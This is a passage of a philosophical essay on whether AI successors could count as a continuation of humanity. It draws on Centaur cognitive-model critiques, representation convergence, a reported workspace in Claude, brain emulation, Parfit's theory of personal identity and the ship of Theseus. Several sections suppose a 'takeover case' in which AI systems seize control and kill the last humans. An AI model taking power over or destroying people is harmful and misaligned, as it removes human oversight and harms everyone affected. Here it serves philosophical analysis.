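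However, predicting a person's next move from her previous ones is easier than behaving like her. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, let Centaur play by itself. In one task, one slot machine pays out 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, until the two swap after 50 turns. People notice within several turns and change machines. Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never changed at all. Similarly, a model that always guesses that a person will repeat her last choice predicts most human choices correctly, but it plays very badly because it never changes machines.

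Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play by itself on a task in which people explore more when they have more turns left. Centaur scored 54.12 on average and people scored 52.78, and Binz and colleagues took this as evidence of human-like behaviour. Namazova and colleagues looked at the choices and found that the number of turns left did not affect Centaur's choices the way it affects people's. Both results can be right, since two players can earn similar scores in different ways.

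In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), researchers at Zhejiang University replaced the instructions of four tasks with an order to answer "J" every time. On all four, Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialised models did. The researchers concluded that it relies on superficial patterns in the data and doesn't really understand instructions. This is a little harsh, because Centaur was trained to predict what people did, and its input showed that the participants were not pressing J every time. But when the researchers deleted everything except the list of past choices, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks. Some of its success must therefore come from regularities in the sequence of button presses, which it can exploit without knowing the task.

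Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object that Centaur proposes no mechanism of thought. Centaur could learn to predict people who remember long lists better than short ones if the data contained them, although no serious theory of human memory allows for such people. Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, also object that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition. According to a press report quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025), they found that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven.

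These objections matter more for continuation than Centaur's exact score does. With enough data, engineers could presumably train a model to predict what crows will do, but nobody would think that crows lived on in it.

### Do capable minds converge?

Capable minds may be alike in more than their behaviour, because they all have to make sense of the same world. A neural network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, called its representation, which we can treat as a point in space. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that as models improve, their representations become more alike, even if one model learned from pictures and another from text. To test this, researchers can take a thousand captioned photographs, give the photographs to one model and the captions to the other, and list each item's nearest neighbours in each model.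 The more the two lists overlap, the more similar the representations.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that larger models can get higher similarity scores merely because they are larger, or because researchers compare many layers and combine the results. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) measured how much similarity remained when they shuffled the data, and corrected for it. After the correction, larger models were still more alike in which items they placed near each other, but the trend towards similarity in the overall arrangement largely disappeared. In the same way, two people might agree on which towns are closest to Lyon but draw very different maps of Europe.

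*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the correction may have removed the trend through the way it handled the choice of layers, so models may be converging overall after all. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns, however, that some of the measured agreement may be chance correlation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence, including convergence with the human brain, "already overwhelming", but finds no consensus on what the representations are converging to.

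*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that if models and brains are approaching a common picture of the world, whatever makes models more alike should also make them more like brains. Researchers can check this by using a model's internal activity to predict brain recordings. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model they trained on human choices, on scans of five people who had each read 1,000 short sentences. The training improved the predictions, but the average correlation rose by only 0.007. Orr and colleagues regard the match between Centaur and the brain as speculative.

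In at least one respect, language models have become less like us as they have improved. People read a word faster if they expect it, so a good model of human expectations should predict reading times. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) shows that models that were better at predicting text also used to be better at predicting reading times, but studies since about 2022 have found the reverse. The newer models predict words that would surprise most readers. Given "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model is likely to predict "Tupelo", which many people never knew or have forgotten. A child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. Models can also access every earlier word of a long text and have little trouble with sentences like "The old man the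 boat", which most people have to read twice.

Oh and Linzen think that engineers could make models more humanlike by giving them less data and worse memories. Such models would be useful to psychologists, but few companies would pay for them. If an AI population were able to run the world, people or other AI systems would probably have selected it for ability, and on this evidence, more capable models can be less humanlike.

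### A workspace inside Claude

The best evidence of similar internal organisation comes from Anthropic. According to global workspace theory, specialised systems do most of the brain's work without our awareness. We become conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace, where many of those systems can use it. We can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it. The theory has rivals, but it makes predictions that researchers can test in a machine.

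In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reported something similar in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began by looking for whatever the model was ready to put into words. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and for each layer ℓ they computed

J<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[∂h<sub>final</sub> / ∂h<sub>ℓ</sub>],

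where h<sub>ℓ</sub> is the model's internal state at that layer, h<sub>final</sub> is its state at the last layer, at the same point in the text or later, and E is an average over a thousand sample texts. The derivative measures how much a small change at layer ℓ would alter what the model goes on to produce. Averaging over many texts picks out what a state disposes the model to say in general, and not only in the text it happens to be reading. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of states they found this way the J-space.

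The J-space does much more than prepare speech. When researchers asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, 9 and then 7 appeared in its J-space, but neither appeared in the sentence. In another experiment, the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then answered that the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Much as in people, the routine work of producing the next word went on without the workspace. When the researchers suppressed the J-space altogether, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning.

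Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". Some enthusiasm is to be expected, since they helped develop the theory and Anthropic invited their commentary. They are also careful to note differences from the human workspace. Loops between brain regions sustain the human workspace, while Claude's layers pass information in one direction, except when Claude reads back the words it has produced. The J-space seems to hold about six coherent ideas at a time, compared with three or four items in human working memory, and its limits may not work like ours.

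Nobody designed this workspace. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution to the problem of flexible thinking, and that brains and machines both converge on it. If so, the likeness is analogous, and we should expect intelligent aliens to have workspaces too. But Claude learned from a huge amount of text by people who had workspaces, and that text may have pushed it towards the same arrangement. Finding a workspace in an equally capable system that had never learned from human data would support Dehaene and Naccache's explanation.

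If likeness counts towards continuation only when it comes from us, the deepest resemblance anyone has found between Claude and people may not count. The turns of phrase Claude picked up from our writing would count, but they are much more superficial.

### Copies, bodies and memories

Dehaene and Naccache also note that Claude lacks a body that occupies a place and produces pleasure or pain, and that talking with someone leaves no lasting trace in its connections. They find it hard to imagine what it would be like to be conscious for one short conversation and then switch off.

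Developers can give a system written notes to consult later, but using them is more like reading a diary than remembering. Developers can also run thousands of copies of one model at once, or merge two related models by averaging their parameters, and neither happens to humans. A person makes promises and plans expecting to have one future. A mind that expected to split into forty minds within hours, and perhaps merge back into one the same day, might have little use for human ideas of promising, jealousy or regret.

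The fact that a mind can be copied does not by itself show that it is unlike ours. If a machine duplicated a person, both the original and the copy would have human minds. The uneven abilities of AI systems are better evidence of difference. The AI model Centaur could remember 256 digits but did worse than people at sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning, a combination that would be very surprising in a person.

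### Emulated brains

Whole-brain emulation would avoid most of these differences. It aims to scan one person's brain, recording its cells and their connections in detail, and build a computer model that processes signals in the same way. If the model is accurate enough, it will match the person in behaviour and internal organisation, and the likeness will come directly from her. The likeness should be equally close whether the transfer happens at once or gradually, as in Moravec's operation.

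Scientists are a long way from emulating a human brain. The fruit fly brain that researchers finished mapping in 2024 has about 140,000 neurons, whereas a human brain has about 86 billion, and a map of connections is not yet a working model. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. Even counting people in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software, they doubt that the total exceeds 5,000. Their report does not address whether an emulation would be conscious or keep its original's personality.

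*Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (Hanson, 2016) compares what emulations and ordinary software would inherit from us. An emulation would have a particular person's mind, with her memories, moods and loyalties, and could move into a human job or friendship with little adjustment. Designed software could be organised quite differently, so Hanson guesses that a society of such machines would resemble our largest software systems more than our cities and firms. He also thinks that people today would influence the distant future more if emulations came before ordinary robots, because the robots would then have to fit into a society that was still largely human.

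He expected emulations within roughly a century and estimated that ordinary robots would need two to four centuries to do almost all jobs. Ten years later, it looks doubtful that emulations will come first. Language models also complicate his comparison, because they are designed software that learns from human writing. They inherit much more from humans than a payroll system does, but they don't reproduce any particular person's mind.

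Even a population of emulations might resemble humanity less than each emulation resembles a human being. Hanson predicts trillions of emulations, most of them copies of fewer than a thousand very clever and hard-working people, with many copies existing only for one short task. Each would have a human mind, but the population might have much less variety than humanity does. This needn't mean that humanity had ended, just as humanity would not end if a plague killed everyone outside Iceland, but it would be a good reason to care who gets scanned.

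### Unusual humans and familiar strangers

Some people can't form lasting memories of new events after a brain injury. Others are born unable to feel pain, and surgeons have cut the connection between the two halves of some patients' brains. Requiring a typical human mind for belonging to humanity would be wrong and cruel, because it would exclude all of these people.

We can avoid the result by comparing populations instead of individuals, so that nobody has to pass a test. But some people already can't form mental images, and humanity would plainly continue if a harmless mutation spread until nobody could. The criterion therefore has to allow a wide range of minds, which means we can't dismiss an AI system just because it lacks one thing that most people have. The argument against today's systems has to be that they differ from us in many ways at once.

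In the evolved case, descendants with the minds of parasites plausibly would not continue us. But minds could fall anywhere between theirs and those of people without mental images, and the criterion doesn't specify where in that range descendants would stop continuing us. It works better as a matter of degree. The severed case easily meets the criterion, because each generation is born with the same kind of brain as ours, even though it has to invent its own languages.

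The case of strangers is harder for the similarity criterion. Beings from another star who share our values might also think as we do, with the same kind of workspace and sense of humor. If similarity were sufficient, their arrival on an empty Earth would mean that humanity had survived, even if they had never heard of us. That is hard to accept, for the same reason that minting a new coin doesn't preserve an identical one that was melted down. The obvious repair is to require that the similarity come from us. Emulations would then pass and the strangers would not, but the criterion would depend on how the successor came about as well as on similarity.

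If we look only at how the minds work, we reach the same verdict on the trained and takeover cases, because two systems can reason in the same way towards opposite goals, as humans often do.

### Consciousness as a condition

None of this addresses whether the successors would feel anything. For Dehaene and Naccache, being conscious of something simply means that it has entered the workspace. They think Claude shows many of the signs that would indicate some degree of consciousness on a view like theirs. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences, and Sauchelli doubts that digital systems can have experiences like ours.

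Suppose a virus took away everyone's conscious experience and changed nothing else. People would still fall in love, complain about the weather and write poems about grief, but they would feel nothing. Many of us would say that humanity, in any sense worth caring about, ended when the virus struck. This suggests that consciousness is necessary for continuation. Dehaene and Naccache would presumably reply that the story makes no sense, because beings who did all this would be conscious. The example will therefore persuade only people who already think that a mind could function exactly like ours without feeling anything.

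Consciousness is certainly not enough to make a successor population a continuation of humanity. Bats are very probably conscious, and they would not continue humanity if they inherited the Earth. Consciousness could determine, at most, whether there would be anyone there at all. We also can't reasonably require a successor's experience to be just like ours, since nobody can check even whether two people see the same red.

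A perfect emulation would match us in behaviour and organisation, so only its consciousness would be left to dispute, and further measurements of behaviour and organisation would not settle that. Dehaene and Naccache propose giving Claude versions of the tests that doctors use on unresponsive patients. One test checks whether a subject can link two events across a delay, and early results suggest that Claude needs its J-space to do this. Even if a system passed every such test, a sceptic could still doubt that it feels anything.

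## Psychological connectedness, from persons to humanity

A successor's similarity to us seemed to count only when it came from us. Parfit's account of survival in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) already includes this condition, because it depends on causal links between a mind at one time and a mind at another. Parfit applied the account to individual persons, but extending it to humanity gives another criterion for continuity. Under this criterion, a successor population continues us to the extent that our memories, projects and character carry on in it through such links.

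### Links and chains

Parfit's account starts from John Locke's idea that memory makes someone the same person over time. Taken strictly, this would mean that nobody could forget anything he had done, but Parfit remarks that he can't remember putting on his shirt that morning. He therefore counts other direct connections too, such as the one between an intention and the later act that carries it out, or the one that holds when someone keeps a belief, desire or trait.

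Psychological connectedness consists of direct psychological connections, and it comes in degrees. A woman today may have several thousand such connections to herself yesterday. Parfit concedes that no precise definition of how many connections are enough for strong connectedness would be plausible. He does count connectedness as strong if the number of connections over a day is at least half the number that hold over each day in the lives of nearly every actual person. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

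A relation is transitive if, whenever X has it to Y and Y has it to Z, X also has it to Z. Identity is transitive, so if Bertie was Bertrand Russell, and Russell was the author of *Why I Am Not a Christian*, then Bertie was the author. Strong connectedness isn't transitive. A woman of fifty is strongly connected to herself yesterday, and was strongly connected yesterday to herself the day before, and so on back for twenty years. But she isn't strongly connected to herself at thirty, because she remembers very little of any one day from that time and has finished or dropped most of the plans she had then. Continuity is transitive because two chains of strong connections that meet at one end make a longer chain. Parfit (1973) compares continuity to being related and connectedness to being closely related. All your relatives are equally your relatives, but some are closer than others.

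Identity can consist only in a transitive relation, so it must consist in continuity rather than connectedness. It doesn't follow that continuity is all we should care about. Suppose you knew that in two days you would remember nothing from before tomorrow. The chain of daily memories would be unbroken, but most people would deeply regret the loss. In 1971 Parfit thought connectedness mattered more than continuity. By 1984 he thought both mattered and knew of no argument for ranking them. He uses "Relation R" to mean connectedness, continuity or both, "with the right kind of cause".

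People disagree about which causes are of the right kind. In one of Parfit's examples, a climber's companion shouts something just before the climber falls and is knocked unconscious. The companion later tells him what the shout was, and years afterwards the climber seems to remember hearing it. He did hear it, but his apparent memory comes from what his companion told him, so it is not a real memory. The Narrow version of the theory accepts only the normal cause, the Wide version any reliable cause, and the Widest any cause.

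The versions differ on whether a traveller survives when a machine scans him, destroys his body and builds an exact replica on Mars. He survives on the two wider versions but not on the Narrow one. Parfit prefers the wider versions and defends them by analogy with artificial eyes. He argues that if a device gave a blind woman the visual experiences she used to have, and the objects in front of her reliably caused them, this would be as good as seeing, even if we refused to call it that.

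### One person becomes two

Parfit's main argument that identity is not what matters is about a man who divides. The man would survive if surgeons moved his whole brain into his identical twin's body. People have survived the loss of one hemisphere, so he would also survive if surgeons moved half of his brain and destroyed the other half. Now suppose he is one of triplets, his body is failing, and both of his brothers have fatal brain injuries. Surgeons put half of his brain into each brother's body. Two people wake up, each with his character and apparent memories of his life.

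The man can't be just one of the two resulting people, because the halves of his brain are exactly alike and nothing could make him one rather than the other. He can't be both either, since the two could live on opposite sides of the world, meet years later and play tennis without recognising each other. The best description is that he is neither. But his relation to each of them is exactly what it would have been if the other transplant had failed, and then we would have said that he survived. "How could a double success be a failure?" Parfit asks. He concludes that the man loses his identity but keeps almost everything that matters.

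He writes this as a formula, PI = R + U, where PI is personal identity and U is the fact that Relation R holds to only one future person. What happens to the other half of the brain determines whether U holds, but it doesn't change the man's relation to this survivor, so most of the value of identity must come from R. U can make a small difference. For example, both survivors might want to write the same book, and the woman who loves them could not give each of them her undivided attention.

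The philosopher David Lewis tried to defend identity by redescribing the case. He held that two people share one body before the operation and go separate ways afterwards. Parfit replies that the stage of life they share, which belongs to the first person, seems just as closely related to the second person's later life as to the first's. If so, Relation R still holds between different people, and so does not coincide with identity.

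Someone who believes in souls can reject this argument, since one survivor might get the man's soul. Parfit accepts that identity could plausibly be what matters if we were such separate entities, but he thinks the evidence suggests we are not.

### Ancestral selves and successive Englands

If identity is not what matters, we need another way to talk about survival. In *Personal Identity*, Parfit (1971) imagined beings like us who reproduce by dividing, as amoebae do. In his later book, he names the first Eve and the fiftieth Quinquagesima. A chain of strong connections joins them, so Eve is Quinquagesima's "ancestral self" and Quinquagesima is one of Eve's "descendant selves". But Quinquagesima remembers nothing of Eve's life, carries out none of her plans and has none of her distinctive traits. She has inherited only abilities that everyone else has too, such as speaking and swimming. Parfit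 reserves "past self" and "future self", which apply by degree, for lives with direct connections between them. He wrote that the first being is as distant from a remote successor as he was from his own great-great-grandson.

Another of his imagined peoples is more like humanity as a whole. They never reproduce or die, but their memories, plans and traits last only for a limited time, perhaps five hundred years. One of them might say "I spent a period exploring the Himalayas" without remembering the mountains or caring about them any more. It would be more informative to say that an earlier self had gone there.

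Parfit made such ideas easier to accept by comparing persons with nations. Most of us think a nation's existence involves only its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory. We don't suppose there is a hidden fact about whether England was the same nation after 1066. Similarly, someone could know everything that happened when the French Socialist Party split in 1881 and still have no answer to whether the party survived as one of the halves. Parfit calls such a question empty, because the possible answers describe the same events in different words. He also compares a person's successive selves to the periods of a nation's history, such as Anglo-Saxon, medieval and Tudor England.

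The comparison with nations helps anyone who wants to apply Relation R to humanity, whatever exactly keeps a nation in existence. The most natural ground for resisting Parfit's view of persons is the common belief that each person has a soul. Very few people believe that humanity has one, so this objection is much weaker for humanity.

### Building the extension

The Canadian Philosophical Association's blog post *Species identity* argues that concern for later people generalises from individuals and present societies to "the whole present species and what might come after it", a line of thought it describes as reminiscent of Parfit. Karpus and Strasser (2025), in *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, apply Relation R to digital replicas of individual people and suggest that a person's continued existence can be a matter of degree. The link-by-link version below is constructed from Parfit's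 definitions, but neither he nor these writers put it forward.

Nobody alive can remember the Black Death, so extending psychological connectedness from persons to humanity requires a kind of memory that can pass between people. Parfit supplies one in answering Bishop Butler, who objected that memory can't explain identity because memory presupposes identity. Someone has a quasi-memory if she seems to remember an experience, somebody did have that experience, and her apparent memory depends on it in the right way. In Parfit's example, surgeons give Jane copies of some of Paul's memory traces, and she then has a quasi-memory of lightning that Paul saw strike a bell tower in Venice, though she has never been there.

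For humanity, records and testimony take the place of memory. They are the normal source of a population's knowledge of its past, so they can meet even the Narrow version. Testimony disqualified the climber's apparent memory because it is an abnormal source for a person's own memories. It does give us less than Jane gets. A reader of Samuel Pepys's diary learns how London burned in 1666 without seeming to remember the heat, much as a woman might know her early childhood only from photographs and family stories.

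Projects handed from one generation to the next play the role for humanity that intentions play for a person. Builders began Cologne Cathedral in 1248, stopped in the sixteenth century and finished it in 1880, using a medieval drawing of the façade rediscovered in 1814. The New Statesman (2020) reports the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that many of our endeavours presuppose later generations. But handing on a project is harder than keeping an intention. If a man who is about to divide into two people forms a plan, both will inherit it and carry it out unless they change their minds. The cathedral's founders had to rely on their descendants wanting to finish it, and for nearly three centuries too few of them wanted to.

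A population's counterpart to character is its shared values and the courts, schools and other institutions that keep them in force. Character matters a great deal; Parfit would rather suffer amnesia than have surgery that gave him "a quite different and obnoxious character". On the Narrow version, a person's character continues through radical change if the change has a normal cause, such as ageing, experience or a deliberate decision, but not if someone tampers with her brain. Similarly, a society that abolishes slavery after a long public argument has changed in a normal way. If a virus rewired everyone's loyalties overnight, the new values, even if better, would not continue the old ones.

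### Ninety per cent at each step

Suppose, for illustration, that each generation passes on 90 per cent of the connections it has with an earlier one, and that every connection is equally likely to be lost. After n generations, the share remaining is 0.9<sup>n</sup>, which is 53 per cent after six generations and 48 per cent after seven. If strong connectedness requires at least half, the eighth generation, which is seven steps from the first, is not strongly connected to it. The eighth generation is still continuous with the first, because each generation is strongly connected to the next. At 25 years to a generation, strong connectedness to the first generation ends after about 175 years.

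Parfit's threshold is half the usual number of connections between one day and the next. By analogy, the threshold here would be half of 90 per cent, or 45 per cent, and the ninth generation, with 43 per cent, would be the first to fall below it. The choice of threshold makes no important difference, because after a thousand years, or forty generations, only about 1.5 per cent of the connections would remain, far below either threshold.

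This is a problem for anyone who thinks strong connectedness is necessary for humanity to continue. By the same arithmetic, we have almost no connection with the people of 1026, yet nobody thinks humanity has ended since then. They could instead require only continuity, or say that connectedness determines how much reason we have to care about later people, not whether humanity still exists.

Real traditions fade less evenly than this. Suppose each generation passes on 99 per cent of one half of the connections and 81 per cent of the other half. The average at the first step is still 90 per cent, but after forty generations about a third remain, nearly all from the durable half. Links can also skip generations, as they did when nineteenth-century masons worked from a medieval drawing. An archive lets people connect directly with an age their grandparents had forgotten, whereas a person rarely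 recovers lost memories.

### An AI from 2026 and a human from 3026

A language model trained on today's record could easily be more connected to us than humans a thousand years from now. Unlike a human generation, a model can be kept unchanged, and if developers did this, it would have as many of our connections in 3026 as it had at the start. If humans lose connections at the even rate, the model would need only 2 per cent of our connections to be more connected to us than the humans of 3026.

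A person's writings can preserve a good deal of how they think. Karpus and Strasser describe DigiDan, a version of the language model GPT-3 that Strasser and others trained further on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Even experts had difficulty telling its answers to philosophical questions from his, and non-philosophers did no better than chance. Dennett considered such replicas counterfeits. Karpus and Strasser ask whether a replica might still extend someone's personhood without being that person. But the experiment tested only whether short written answers resembled Dennett's, and a system could pass without having his plans or attachments.

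A successor to humanity can likewise have many links of memory to us but few of intention. A model may be able to describe every proposal for ending malaria, but it carries on the project only if it works towards that end because we did. Some links of memory also count for little. Eve's remote successor shares general abilities with her, and Parfit doesn't treat these as distinctive connections. Knowledge of arithmetic and chemistry is similar, since any capable species would have it, whereas our jokes, quarrels and stories connect a successor to us in particular.

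A population of AI systems that ran a world would probably not stay as it was in 2026 either. If its members replaced themselves every two years and each new model kept 90 per cent of the previous one's connections, their connectedness to the 2026 systems would fall below half in fourteen years, far sooner than it would among humans. The population could avoid this by training every new model on the original record, but the humans of 3026 could also read that record if they still cared about it.

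Even if the AI systems stayed closer to us, we might not prefer them. In Parfit's view, the value to me of a future person depends both on how connected we are and on what I think of that person's features. He imagines hypnosis that removes his untidiness, laziness, fear of flying, nicotine addiction and all his memories of a wretched life. He would be much less connected to the man who woke up, but he would be better off. If future humans forgot how to wage war, that might be a welcome change of the same kind.

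Suppose monks in 1026 had built a machine that shared their beliefs and purposes, and it was still running in their abbey today. It would be more psychologically connected to the people of 1026 than we are, but we would not say that medieval humanity had continued in the machine rather than in us. We might be biased, since we are one of the candidates, and the monks might well have chosen the machine. Still, the example suggests that closeness to humanity at one moment is the wrong measure of continuation, because a successor that preserved only that moment would miss most of what humanity became.

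### What the links decide

The beings in the stranger case have no connectedness with us, because even the Widest version of the theory requires some cause, and nothing about us caused their values. In the severed case, records, projects and institutions stop at the end of each generation, so the chain breaks every time. Like cultural transmission, connectedness explains what is lost in this case but is implausible as a necessary condition for continuing humanity. In the evolved case, connectedness would have almost vanished after a million years. Continuity would survive if each generation taught the next, but not if our descendants had become mindless parasites.

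Emulations do best, at least at first, because each would inherit almost all of one person's memories, plans and character. A scan is the wrong kind of cause on the Narrow version, but few people who accept Relation R would insist on that version.

Connectedness can distinguish the trained case from the takeover case, which biological descent, making, cultural transmission and similarity of minds could not. Both populations learned from our record, but the one that took over has dropped our projects and values, so it lacks most of the links of intention and character. The difference is one of degree and comes from the successors' goals, so a population that took over by force and then pursued our aims faithfully would be as connected to us as a peaceful one.

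### Whose future would it be?

A person can have several experiences at once in a single consciousness, as Parfit did when he saw sunlight on his desk, felt his fingers move and heard the wind in the leaves while typing. Humanity has no such single consciousness. That alone doesn't prevent us from extending psychological connectedness to humanity, because Parfit treats the unity of a life over time separately from the unity of consciousness at one moment. He also cites patients whose hemispheres surgeons had disconnected, and who seemed to have two streams of consciousness at once. If one person can have two streams, psychological connections over time don't require a single stream.

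The lack of a shared consciousness is a stronger objection to the idea that we should care about humanity's future as each of us cares about our own. I can dread tomorrow's pain as something I will feel, but nobody can dread humanity's pain in 3026 in that way. Parfit noticed a similar difference between self-concern and love. We may be greatly distressed that someone we love will suffer, but we don't anticipate feeling the pain.

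Parfit left open whether Relation R gives us reason for special concern about our own futures. His Extreme Claim says that we have no such reason if a person's survival consists only in physical and psychological links. His Moderate Claim says that Relation R does give us one. He found both claims defensible and had no argument that refuted either. The case of division shows that identity adds little to Relation R, but it can't show that R gives us reasons. The same uncertainty applies when the account is extended to humanity.

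Concern for humanity may have a source other than psychological connectedness. According to the New Statesman, Scheffler points to the despair most people would feel if extinction were imminent. He takes it as a sign that we are committed to a procession of generations in which we have a place. People can feel that despair without holding any theory of connectedness, so it supports caring about posterity more than it supports using connectedness as the criterion for a continuation of humanity.

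Perhaps concern should also fade as connections do. Mogensen (2019), in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿*, considers whether a generation may give less weight to later ones because they are more distant kin. He answers Parfit's objections to this idea, identifies several limitations himself, and argues that these limitations largely disappear when a decision concerns the global community as a whole. If he is right, fading concern is at least defensible. But a successor that is closer kin to us may be less psychologically connected to us. For example, a remote descendant might have fewer of our memories than an AI system does.

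### When humanity divides

Humans and AI systems may both continue to exist. Suppose that by 2040 AI systems have inherited much of our knowledge and many of our projects and values, and that the two populations develop separately from then on. The humanity of 2040 would be in roughly the same position as the man whose brain the surgeons divide.

The parallel is inexact because the two halves of his brain were alike, while the human and AI lines differ. The human line keeps our bodies and our ways of raising children, so it would be less arbitrary to identify humanity with that line. Robert Nozick's rule that identity goes to the closest continuer would probably give the same result. A population can also have scattered members, which a person cannot, so it would make sense to speak of one humanity with human and AI members for as long as they shared a life. Once they had become strangers,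 calling them one humanity would be as strained as calling the two tennis players one man.

If Parfit is right, though, the choice of name matters little. The AI line's relation to the humanity of 2040 doesn't depend on whether the human line survives, just as the man's relation to one survivor doesn't depend on whether the other transplant succeeds. People who would accept AI systems as our continuation after we had gone should therefore accept them as a continuation while we are still here.

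The trained case is a division in which one line then dies out. In Parfit's similar Branch-Line Case, a new scanner makes a replica on Mars without destroying the traveller on Earth, but it damages his heart, and he has only days to live. His replica promises to love his wife, care for his children and finish his book. Parfit argues that this prospect is about as good as ordinary survival, but he also has the dying man discover "how unconsoling these thoughts are".

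The last humans could have even less consolation. Continuity runs in one direction through time, so two branches that share an ancestor are not continuous with each other. For example, the replica inherits nothing from what the traveller does after the scan. If the AI systems had stopped learning from people in 2040, they would carry on the humanity of 2040, but they would have no psychological connection with a woman born in 2100, only a shared ancestry.

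They would be closer to her if the two lines kept learning from each other. Parfit also imagined beings who fuse every autumn and divide every spring. After enough years, everyone alive may have everyone from an earlier date as an ancestral self, so calling someone an ancestral self would convey little. If people and AI systems exchanged ideas, projects and habits for centuries, the human and AI populations of 2200 would each continue both populations of 2040, and it would be pointless to ask which one was humanity's real heir.

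In the takeover case, one branch destroys the other. The humanity of 2040 would be like a man who divides into two people, one of whom murders the other. He would still have a future self, but he might take little comfort in it. Parfit says that someone who lives for socialism and Wagner should dread fusing with a conservative who hates Wagner, because his relation to the resulting "tone-deaf floating voter" might be nearly as bad as death. Being succeeded by AI systems that remembered everything about us but rejected nearly everything we cared about would be worse than such a fusion.

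## Gradual replacement and the ship of Theseus

AI systems could replace humanity gradually, taking over jobs and offices one at a time while people had fewer children each year. Unlike when a population divides and one branch destroys the other, there might be no moment at which to ask who survived, and nobody alive would see humanity end. Some people find that reassuring. According to the gradual overlap criterion, a successor population continues humanity if it takes our place in many small steps, with old and new members living side by side throughout.

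### Two ships

The standard puzzle about gradual replacement comes from Plutarch's life of Theseus. The Athenians preserved the ship that had carried the mythical king home from Crete, replacing its planks as they rotted. Plutarch reports that philosophers used the ship as a stock example and disagreed about whether it was still the same ship. Experimenters have since asked ordinary people the same question.

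Navies face this puzzle too. The American frigate *Constitution*, launched in 1797, may have as little as 8 per cent of its original timber, but its admirers still call it Old Ironsides and don't think of it as a replica. But Charles Bonaparte wrote in a 1905 Navy report that it was not the vessel that had captured the British *Guerriere*.

Thomas Hobbes made the puzzle harder in 1655 by supposing that someone kept the old planks as the Athenians discarded them and later reassembled them in the same order. This ship would have the original parts in their original arrangement, so it would surely be Theseus's ship. If the repaired ship is also Theseus's ship, then two ships are one and the same, which Hobbes called absurd. He answered that whether a ship is still the same ship depends on what we are naming. If "ship" means certain matter in a certain shape, the ship lasts only as long as the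 matter does, and a half-repaired ship is partly the same ship and partly not.

Robert Nozick's 1981 answer is the closest continuer view, which holds that a thing survives as whichever later thing continues it most closely, provided that it is close enough. Cooper (2008), in *Nozick, Parfit, and Platonic Glasses*, explains that closeness combines several kinds of continuity, each with its own weight. Hobbes's version is so hard because material and working structure arguably count equally for a ship. The rebuilt ship has the original planks, but the repaired one has been a working ship throughout. If nobody had collected the old planks, the repaired ship would easily be the closest continuer.

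This means you can't tell whether the repaired ship is Theseus's just by examining it and its history. You also have to know whether someone has been rebuilding a rival ship elsewhere. In *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, Slors (2004) defends this dependence on outside facts, arguing that no theory of personal identity without it can solve the problem Nozick was addressing.

The dependence has a disturbing result for humanity. While humans and AI systems both exist, humans are presumably the closest continuer of the humanity of 2026. If the humans die out, the AI systems become the closest continuer. If they are also close enough, they become humanity at that moment, even if they killed the last humans themselves. A defender could set the standard of closeness high enough to exclude the killers, but nothing in the view determines how high it should be.

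### The argument from small steps

A supporter of gradual succession can argue as follows.

1. Replacing one human being with one AI system never ends humanity.
2. A gradual succession consists entirely of such replacements.
3. So humanity survives a gradual succession.

The argument has the same form as the sorites, an ancient paradox named after the Greek word for a heap. If you take one grain from a heap of sand, you still have a heap, so by repeating the step often enough you can apparently show that a single grain is a heap. Both premises of the argument about humanity seem true, because there are more than eight billion people and it is hard to believe that humanity could depend on any one of them.

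Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong, and Weber's *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* lists the main options. One particular grain may make the difference, though we can't discover which. There may be many equally good ways to make "heap" precise, each with its own boundary. Or there may be borderline cases, in which something is neither clearly a heap nor clearly not one. On the first two options some replacement ends humanity, and on the third it isn't clearly true that none does.

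Weber finds it much harder to accept borderline cases of our own survival than of an ordinary object's. A patient wants to know whether she will wake up, and "there is no answer" sounds like nonsense to her. Borderline cases of humanity's survival are easier to accept. Latin turned into Italian although no generation of Latin speakers had children who spoke Italian, and nobody thinks the change must have a hidden date. Humanity could also end gradually, with no exact date on which it ended.

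Parfit used series of small changes to show how little such arguments prove. In the Physical Spectrum, as Parfit (1987) later described it, a future person has some proportion of the cells in Parfit's brain and body, from all to none, and exact duplicates replace the rest. Another series changes only his mind, a little at a time. Pomona College's *Problems of Philosophy Fall 2023* (2023) gives the tempting inference: if you could survive one such change, it seems that you could survive them all.

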